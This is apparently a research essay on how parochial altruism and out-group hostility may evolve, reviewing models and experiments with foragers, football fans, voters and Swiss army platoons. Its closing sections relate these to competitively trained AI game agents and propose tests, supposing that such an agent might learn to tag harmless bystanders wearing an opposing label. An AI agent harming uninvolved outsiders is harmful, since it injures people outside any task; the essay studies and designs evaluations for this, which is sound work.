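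If the war had ended in a draw and each group had replaced its own dead, the fighters' share would have fallen to 52 per cent. On these figures, war raises the fighters' share on average as long as North wins more than about 30 per cent of the time. For the trait to spread overall, North must win more often than that, because fighters also lose out in peacetime by helping their group and missing the benefits of contact with outsiders.

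Choi and Bowles calculate that a typical parochial altruist, who fights for the group, would leave substantially more offspring by switching to another type, even after allowing for the group's greater risk of defeat with one fewer fighter. The trait survives because most people who benefit from a victory are other fighters. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many fighters mostly fight groups with fewer.

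Neither parochialism nor altruism lasts without the other. Parochials in a group without altruists provoke hostile meetings and lose the benefits of contact with other groups, but nobody fights for them. Altruists in a peaceful population make their group richer, but the model fixes each group's size, so a rich group has no more children than a poor one.

The simulated population spends most of its time near one of two stable states. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of people carry each trait, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85 per cent carry each trait, two-thirds of people are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Chance events occasionally move the population from one state to the other, sometimes in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

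People in the warlike state have something close to a parochial disposition. Parochials are hostile to every other group, including groups they have no hope of beating, so they often give up the benefits of peaceful contact without gaining anything. But Choi and Bowles's model included only two options, hostility to all outsiders or to none, so it shows only that indiscriminate hostility can beat indiscriminate tolerance. A more selective person, who traded with strong neighbours and attacked weak ones, might have outcompeted both.

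### Favouritism without attack

Favouritism can evolve without war. In a model by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006), agents live on a grid, and each has a colour that doesn't determine its behaviour. Each agent inherits one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Helping lowers an agent's own chance of reproducing and raises its neighbour's, and offspring settle next to their parents. Most agents end up helping only their own colour.

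Suppose that helping a neighbour takes 1 point from the helper and gives the neighbour 3. An agent has three neighbours of its own colour, who all help it, and one of another colour, who doesn't. It gets 6 points if it helps only its own colour, 5 if it helps everyone and 9 if it helps nobody. But if it helps nobody, its children, who settle beside it, won't help one another either. Families whose members help one another do better in the long run, and colour is a rough guide to who belongs to the family.

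The worst Hammond and Axelrod's agents can do to an outsider is refuse to help, so the model explains favouritism but not hostility. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a later study of the same model, also casts doubt on the role of favouritism. It finds that agents cooperate more when there are no groups, and that the original results depend on assumptions about how agents are spread across the grid.

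### Repetition and rivalry together

Tonini and Galke took the idea for their test of language models from *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024), which compares two common explanations for why people help someone they will never meet again. One is that our ancestors mostly dealt with the same few people repeatedly, so we treat group members as if the relationship will continue. The other is that groups of cooperators defeated groups of selfish people.

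In the modelled game, two players each start with the same amount. The first can give any part of it to the second, who receives double. The second can then give something back, which is also doubled. If each starts with 10 points, both end up with 20 when they each give 10, and with 10 when neither gives anything.

Players inherit how much they give at first and how they respond to what they get:

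- Escalators give more than they received, so two of them soon give everything.
- De-escalators give less than they received, so two of them end up giving nothing.
- Ambiguous players give more after a small gift and less after a large one. For example, one might give 3 after receiving 0 and 7 after receiving 10.

The researchers simulated 40 groups of 24 people under 936 combinations of assumptions. When pairs within a group played 100 rounds and groups didn't compete, escalators often took over at first. Once everyone gave generously from the start, it hardly mattered how strongly anyone escalated, so that trait changed at random. Some of the resulting escalators were easy to exploit. For example, a partner could profit by giving less to someone who always gave everything. Ambiguous players then spread, de-escalators replaced them, and cooperation collapsed. Extending the game to 1,000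 rounds didn't prevent this.

Competition between groups also usually failed to produce cooperation on its own. It succeeded only if few people moved between groups, the richer group was very likely to win, and people moved before playing the game. If they moved afterwards, they took their earnings with them, so a cooperative group lost its advantage just before it had to compete. Cooperative groups also sometimes had to compete against their own descendants, which were just as cooperative.

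With both repetition and competition, cooperation survived under a much wider range of conditions. Repetition made cooperation within a group advantageous but fragile, and competition favoured groups in which cooperation hadn't yet collapsed. The groups didn't need to differ much. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies was between groups rather than within them.

When cooperation evolved in this way, people gave little to outsiders at first and then gave even less. This was partly because dealings with outsiders had little effect on how many children someone had, so selection on how to treat them was weak and some of that behaviour drifted. People in the model also couldn't attack an outsider during the game or choose to start a fight, because the program determined when groups competed.

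### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had members of two horticultural groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once for money. The groups live about 30 kilometres apart in Papua New Guinea's Western Highlands, and nobody remembered any fighting between them. Each player received 5 kina, about half of what a well-paid labourer earned in a day, and knew only the other player's group. Second players decided in advance how they would respond to every possible gift.

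First players gave much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. They may have cared less about outsiders or expected less back from them. The second players' choices are easier to interpret, because the game ended after their move and they had nothing more to gain. On average, they gave back more than they had received when the first player was from their own group, and less when the first player was an outsider.

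That doesn't make them hostile. A second player who cared only about money would have returned nothing, but these players returned more to outsiders who had been more generous. They seem to have felt some obligation to outsiders, though less than to their own people. The game had no option to pay to hurt anyone.

The results fit the model that combines repetition and competition, but they can't show that this is how the behaviour evolved. The participants may have learned it from their families and neighbours. Group competition alone also predicts this pattern under its three narrow conditions.

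An earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Choi and Bowles cite, did let people pay to harm others, with each unit spent taking three from the person punished. Participants punished people who had been ungenerous to a member of their language group, and punished outsiders more severely than their own people. This is closer to hostility, but those punished had already treated a group member badly, so the result doesn't show how participants would have treated a harmless stranger.

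### Did ancestral groups fight enough?

Choi and Bowles's results depend on how people lived more than about 7,000 years ago, before written records. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe the evidence for the model's assumptions about ancestral conflict as mixed. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the theory implausible.

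Choi and Bowles have a partial reply. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeology and studies of foragers. But that estimate comes from an earlier paper by Bowles and, as Efferson and colleagues point out, we would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died. In Choi and Bowles's model, the losses fall heavily on groups with few fighters, and a gap of 40 percentage points in the share of fighters is enough to wipe out the losing side. When Choi and Bowles reduced the losers' deaths, parochial altruists became less common. Larger groups and more migration had the same effect, because they made groups more alike.

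Other assumptions in Choi and Bowles's model worked against their theory. People chose mates at random within their group, and groups couldn't grow by cooperating in peacetime. A quarter of each generation also changed groups, and that much mixing reduces the differences between groups that the theory requires.

Other explanations don't need self-sacrifice. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, wars result from individuals pursuing their own reproductive interests, without selection between groups. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that some researchers trace human cooperation to shared child-rearing or the demands of finding food rather than to war.

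### Do loyalty and hostility belong together?

People in Choi and Bowles's model inherit the two traits separately but need both to fight. A tolerant altruist will give up resources for the group but won't defend it when outsiders attack. The model therefore excludes an obvious competitor, the person who trades peacefully and fights only in self-defence. A group of such people might keep the benefits of contact and still be hard to conquer. If the model had included them, selection might have favoured loyalty with much less hostility.

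Researchers also mean different things by parochial altruism. *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* (Böhm, 2016) defines it as helping one's group at a personal cost while either not benefiting outsiders "or even harming" them. Hammond and Axelrod's agents help their group at a personal cost but do not harm outsiders.

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they have no evidence for the genes in their model. They suggest extending it to traits people learn from parents and peers, since teaching can redirect or even override parochialism. The extended model is easier to test, because conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial within a lifetime or a few generations.

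Böhm and colleagues found only partial support for this. They studied 111 Nyangatom men in Ethiopia, some living near a hostile border and others several days' walk away. Men near the border gave more to an unknown Nyangatom, as the theory predicts, but men in the two locations hardly differed in how they split money between a Nyangatom and a member of a hostile group. By contrast, in a study of 236 Americans, participants who saw the conflict between two groups as intense favoured their own side slightly more but were no more altruistic. Neither study assigned people to conflict at random, and the Nyangatom men living away from the border may have felt just as strongly about the enemy.

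The American participants were also more parochial towards some groups than others, which Choi and Bowles's model can't represent because it treats parochialism as a single trait. Rusch and colleagues describe another result that fits the model poorly. In Northern Ireland, people gave less to charity during an outbreak of violence, even to charities on their own side, so conflict evidently doesn't always strengthen loyalty.

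### Foragers and game agents

Population-based training resembles evolution because it replaces weaker agents with slightly altered copies of more successful ones. The table compares Choi and Bowles's foragers with DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents.

| Question | Foragers | Capture-the-flag agents |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads? | The traits of people with more surviving children, many of them winners of wars | The networks and reward weights of agents likely to beat weaker ones |
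| How long do groups last? | Many generations, unless another group destroys them | One match |
| What does harming outsiders cost? | A risk of death and the loss of peaceful exchange | Some time, while a successful tag earns reward |
| Can an individual change sides? | Yes, a quarter of each generation does | Yes, between matches |

In Choi and Bowles's model, altruistic foragers lose out to selfish members of their own group, and only war makes up for this. The biggest difference in DeepMind's system is that an agent couldn't lose out to its own teammate, because agents were compared as pairs of identical copies. Teamwork could spread just because it won matches, so the model's main reason for hostility to accompany loyalty doesn't apply.

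On the other hand, hostility is much less of a disadvantage for the game agents. A hostile forager gives up peaceful exchange, so hostility has to bring enough victories to make up for the loss. Capture the flag has no such exchange. An agent that enjoyed harming opponents would lose matches only if it chased them at the wrong moments, and evolution doubled the agents' internal reward for tagging. Agents can win this game without hostility, but selection would do little to remove it.

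Shuffling teams may not remove hostility from game agents. In the forager model, hostility persists even though a quarter of each generation moves to another group. Foragers who move remain parochial and direct their hostility at whoever is now outside their group, including their former neighbours. Hammond and Axelrod's agents keep their colour for life, so their favouritism is a poorer guide to agents that switch teams between matches.

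The foragers also inherit a fixed trait that the modellers chose in advance, whereas a game agent's network learns during its lifetime and can represent far more selective rules. So we can't infer from Choi and Bowles's model whether a network would learn anything as crude as hostility to all outsiders.

The most useful parallel may be how Efferson's simulated people treated outsiders. Selection closely shaped their behaviour within the group, because it mattered for survival, but left much of their behaviour towards outsiders to chance. Capture the flag has no bystanders, so selection there may leave even more of an agent's behaviour towards bystanders to chance.

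## Experiments with people that separate helping one's group from harming another

A fighter in Choi and Bowles's model helps their own group and kills outsiders in the same act, so the act doesn't show which of the two they wanted. Likewise, a football fan who joins a brawl may want to protect friends, hurt the other side's fans, or both. Experimenters can separate these motives by letting people help their group without hurting outsiders, or hurt outsiders without helping their group.

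### One way to contribute, then two

The psychologist Gary Bornstein designed a game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which two groups of three people play and each person either keeps some money or contributes it to their group's effort. Contributing costs the individual money, helps their group and harms the other group, so a person might contribute to help their own group, to harm the other, or both.

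Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, added a second pool of money that helps the contributor's group as much as the first but doesn't affect outsiders. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, replaced the harmful pool with one that helps both groups. The table shows the effect of each choice in their version, in euros.

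| Choice | Self | Each of two groupmates | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help own group and harm outsiders | +20 | +20 | −20 |
| Help own group only | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Help both groups | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Bornstein's game offers only the first two choices. A player who contributes gives up €20, while their groupmates gain €40 in total and the outsiders lose €60 in total. Each player ends up with €40 if all six keep their money, and with nothing if all six contribute.

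Suppose Anna gives each groupmate's gain a weight of 0.6 and doesn't care about outsiders. Contributing is worth −20 + 0.6 × 40 = 4 to her. Ben doesn't care about his groupmates but gives outsiders' gains a weight of −0.4, so contributing is worth −20 + 0.4 × 60 = 4 to him. Both contribute in Bornstein's game, so nobody could tell them apart. Halevy's extra pool lets Anna help her group without harming anyone, but Ben still has to use the harmful pool to hurt outsiders.

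Most contributors behaved more like Anna. According to Weisel and Böhm's summary, contributions to the harmful pool were about 30 per cent in Bornstein's game but only about 6 per cent when the harmless pool was available. Total contributions also rose, so some people had apparently been holding back because they didn't want to hurt the other group.

Even 6 per cent may overstate the hostility, because the two pools cost the contributor the same and someone indifferent to outsiders might have picked the harmful one at random. But even a slight dislike of outsiders would have made the harmful pool more attractive, and hardly anyone chose it. These players could have widened the gap between groups for free, whereas Tajfel's schoolboys gave up some of their own group's money to do so.

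A later experiment comes closer to testing whether competition leaves a lasting habit. The groups first played several rounds in which the harmful pool was the only way to contribute, and then the experimenters added the harmless one. Weisel and Böhm report that people still overwhelmingly preferred to help their group without harming the other. But a few rounds in a laboratory are far milder training than the hundreds of thousands of matches a game-playing agent goes through.

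### Real rivals

Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to hate one another, so Weisel and Böhm repeated the experiment with groups that had more. They recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including Borussia Dortmund and Schalke, whose rivalry is perhaps the fiercest in the league. Each fan belonged to a group of three supporters of the same club. The opposing group supported that same club, another club with which it had no special rivalry, or its arch-rival.

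A second study used 1,550 students who supported one of four mainstream German parties. Their opponents supported the same party, a likely coalition partner, a party from the other side of politics, or the far-right NPD, which the students saw as morally opposed to them.

The next table shows the percentage of contributors who chose the pool that was worse for outsiders. These approximate figures are calculated from the estimates of Weisel and Böhm's statistical model.

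| Opposing group | Harmed outsiders instead of leaving them alone | Left outsiders alone instead of helping them |
|---|---|---|
| Same football club | 33 | 13 |
| Club with no special rivalry | 22 | 37 |
| Arch-rival | 33 | 67 |
| Same party | 11 | 15 |
| Likely coalition partner | 11 | 29 |
| Party from the other side | 17 | 33 |
| Far-right NPD | 49 | 85 |

Fans chose harm more often than participants in the laboratory experiments, but they harmed supporters of their own club about as often as supporters of the arch-rival. Hatred of a rival club can't explain why they harmed both groups at similar rates. Some people may want to beat whoever is on the other side of a game, and others may not have cared which pool they used. The comparison between clubs is imprecise because each version of the experiment had only about 44 fans. The data are compatible with the odds of harm being more than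 twice as high against the arch-rival's supporters as against fellow supporters, or less than half as high.

Rivalry had a much clearer effect when people could withhold help. Two-thirds of contributors refused to let their arch-rivals benefit, although helping them would have cost nothing extra. The NPD's supporters were the only opponents whom about half of contributors actively harmed, and the other half chose the harmless pool.

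These results don't fit a single fixed weight on outsiders' welfare. In both versions of the game, the less friendly pool leaves each outsider €20 worse off than the alternative and makes no difference to the contributor's own side, so an agent with such a weight would choose the same way in both. People chose differently in the two versions, and one explanation Weisel and Böhm offer is that people judge causing a bad outcome by acting more harshly than letting it happen. A study that measures only active harm could therefore miss a good deal of ill will.

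### Swiss army platoons

Football fans choose their club, and people who choose the same club may resemble one another in other ways. *Competition Between Organizational Groups* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by studying officers whom the Swiss army had randomly assigned to platoons. An earlier version, *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (2010), sets out the design. The 525 officers took part during the third week of a four-week course. By then the platoons were real social groups, and half the officers spent off-duty time with members of their own platoon at least twice a week.

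Some of the officers played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each had 20 points and could either keep them or pass them to the other player, who would receive double. Without competition between platoons, officers were 18 percentage points more likely to pass their points to someone from their own platoon than to someone from another. Different officers played a second version, in which every member of the platoon with the highest average earnings received a bonus of 20 points. In that version, the gap was 36 percentage points.

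The gap grew because officers cooperated more with their own platoon. They didn't cooperate less with others, even though passing points to a member of another platoon could now help a rival win the bonus. Goette and colleagues point out that the bonus was too small for a selfish officer to gain by cooperating, so the increase must reflect some concern for others. But officers need not have become more loyal. Passing points within the platoon now also improved every comrade's chance of a bonus, so an officer who cared about his comrades no more than before had more reason to do it.

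A separate group of 244 officers decided whether to punish the players. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 10 of them on one player, who lost 3 points for every point spent. The experimenters calculated the bonus before subtracting any punishments, so punishing a rival couldn't help the punisher's platoon win. Punishment also couldn't change how the players behaved during the course, because they learned their results by post after it had ended and the platoons had broken up.

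The table shows the average number of points officers spent on punishment, as estimated by Goette and colleagues' model. It covers cases where the punished player's partner had cooperated and came from a different platoon than the punisher.

| Player whom the officer could punish | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Own platoon, kept the points | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Other platoon, kept the points | 4.6 | 5.4 |
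| Own platoon, passed the points | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Other platoon, passed the points | 2.2 | 4.9 |

Without competition, officers punished selfish players about twice as much as generous ones, whichever platoon the players belonged to. Competition made officers more lenient towards selfish members of their own platoon and much harsher towards generous members of other platoons. On average, they spent nearly 5 points to take almost 15 from a generous member of another platoon.

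This is the clearest evidence of hostility in the strict sense among these experiments. An officer who gives up 1 point to take 3 acts as though each point the other player loses is worth at least a third of a point to him. Officers may have been retaliating, because two generous players from a rival platoon raised that platoon's average and so its chance of the bonus. But officers also gave up about 4.3 points to take points from outsiders who had helped the officer's own platoon by passing their points to one of its members.

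Some of the spending probably wasn't hostility. Officers spent about 2 points punishing generous members of their own platoon with or without competition, perhaps because they could only punish or do nothing. That may also explain why these results differ so much from Halevy's, whose players could help their group without harming anyone. Goette and colleagues had published the results without competition in 2006, so if the two versions involved different intakes of officers, differences between the intakes could account for part of the change.

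The experiment also leaves two gaps that matter for trained agents. All the other platoons were competing for the bonus, so the officers punished opponents, not bystanders. And nobody removed the bonus afterwards to see whether the hostility lasted. Goette and colleagues suggest that such motives may lie dormant in people until circumstances trigger them. Officers offered the bonus were more hostile than the others within a single 45-minute session, which fits that suggestion better than the idea that competition slowly taught them a motive they didn't have. The case for worrying about team-trained agents depends on competition creating a new one.

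### The average size of favouritism

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments in which people could cooperate with members of their own group or with outsiders. People cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about a group member will be more cooperative than one about an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if group membership made no difference.

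The effect was weaker, at 0.19, when one person divided money and the other had no say. It was stronger, at 0.42, when each person's result depended on what the other did. Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew they belonged to the same group than when only one of them knew.

These differences suggest that people favour their group partly because they expect something in return. In *Unbounded Indirect Reciprocity*, Romano, Balliet and Wu describe the theory of bounded generalised reciprocity, which holds that people cooperate to keep a good reputation within their own group and have no such reason to cooperate with outsiders. Being kind can't improve someone's reputation within the group if nobody knows that they belong to it. However, in the paper's five experiments, people also treated outsiders better when their own reputation was at stake, which complicates the theory.

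Balliet and colleagues concluded that the bias came from favouring the in-group rather than from treating outsiders worse than one would otherwise treat a stranger. Everett and colleagues also think that concern for one's own group usually matters more, though they cite evidence that people sometimes take pleasure in outsiders' misfortunes. But hostility is hard to detect in a cooperation game, because the worst a player can do is refuse to cooperate, which a selfish player does too. Competition produced no visible hostility among the Swiss officers who played the same kind of game, but plenty among those who could punish.

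To separate favouritism from derogation, experimenters need to include someone who belongs to neither group. *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment* (2014) used this comparison for people who had broken a norm. Participants punished outsiders more than they punished unaffiliated people, and punished members of their own group less, so both favouritism and derogation were at work.

Later studies of cooperation broadly confirm the favouritism. *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* found an effect of similar size when students played with ten people from their own university and ten from another, and the bias developed as they kept playing. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher towards in-group members. At those odds, someone who was generous to outsiders half the time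 would be generous to their own group 82 per cent of the time. People who were more generous in general also discriminated more. This makes sense if favouritism is mainly extra generosity towards one's own group, because people who are rarely generous to anyone can't favour their own group by much.

### Competing harder against one's own side

*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) found that people fought members of their own group harder than they fought outsiders. The researchers had expected the reverse, because people who help their own group more might also be expected to fight outsiders harder.

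The participants, from 51 countries, each had 10 units of money and played as an attacker or a defender. Both players secretly decided how much to spend on the contest, and neither got that money back. An attacker who spent more than the defender took whatever the defender had left. For example, if the attacker spends 6 and the defender spends 4, the attacker keeps 4 units and takes the defender's remaining 6. The attacker ends up with 10 units and the defender with none, whereas they started with 20 between them.

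People spent more against opponents from their own country than against foreigners or people of unknown nationality. The difference was only about a third of a unit in both attack and defence, but it was in the same direction in every country. In Kenya, where the researchers compared ethnic groups, people spent more on defence against their own group but not significantly more on attack. A history of violence between two groups made no difference.

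In a British sample, participants entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners, and also spent more on attacking compatriots. How much a participant favoured compatriots in the trust game didn't predict how much more they spent on attacking compatriots than foreigners.

Romano and colleagues find that this behaviour emerges when people think resources within their group are scarce. A successful attacker gains money, so the behaviour isn't hostility in the strict sense. Nationality may also be a weak bond between anonymous people online. The result is still a good reason not to infer how an agent will treat its rivals from how generously it treats its teammates, or the other way round.

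### Giving these tests to trained agents

Halevy's game suits agents built on language models, which can read a table of payoffs. It would improve on the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Chen, whose agents could not harm an outsider without benefiting their own side. Experimenters should make the harmful pool give the agent's group slightly less than the harmless pool, so that an agent indifferent to outsiders avoids it. Suppose the harmful pool gives the agent and each groupmate 19 points instead of 20, while each outsider still loses 20. An agent with a weight of 0.5 on its groupmates loses 2 points of value by choosing the harmful pool, so it chooses the harmless one if it is indifferent to outsiders. If its weight on outsiders is −0.2, it gains 12 from their losses and chooses harm.

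The same agents should also play Weisel and Böhm's version, in which they can withhold help. A language model may have learned the human view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so it could look harmless in a game where it must act to harm outsiders and spiteful in one where it only has to withhold help. Its training data probably also includes descriptions of these experiments, so the games should use unfamiliar wording and payoffs.

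An agent trained only in a video game can't read a payoff table, and teaching it what a new pool does could change the disposition the experimenter wants to measure. The punishment game is easier to adapt, because a capture-the-flag agent already knows how to tag. Experimenters could add two helpless players who can't touch the flags to DeepMind's "fetch" test, in which agents collected flags without opponents. One player would wear the opposing team's colours and the other a new colour. Tagging either of them would take time away from collecting flags. The player in the new colour corresponds to the unaffiliated person in the 2014 punishment study. If the agent tags only the player in the opposing team's colours, it has learned to target opponents rather than outsiders in general.

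Researchers could also make a better comparison than the platoon experiment did by training copies of one network with and without rival teams. The copies would start with identical dispositions, whereas Goette and colleagues could assume only that their groups of officers were alike on average.

Human results are a poor guide to what such a test would find, because AI agents may lack the motives behind them. DeepMind's agents changed partners every match and had no record of past favours, so if they favour teammates, reputation can't be the reason. It could be a reason for language-model agents with a shared log, since Chen's agents did respond to how others had behaved.

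A Dota 2 hero that loses a point for dying can learn something that works like fear of dangerous opponents. If it recognises danger by the opposing team's label, it might also attack a stranger who has that label but can't hurt it.

People's restraint may not carry over to AI agents either. Most of Halevy's players avoided the harmful pool even though using it would have cost them nothing extra, and many of Weisel and Böhm's students wouldn't actively harm supporters of a party they found morally repugnant. These people had grown up among others who disapprove of hurting people for no reason. An agent trained only to win matches has not been exposed to that disapproval, so the low rates of harm among people are weak evidence that it would hold back.
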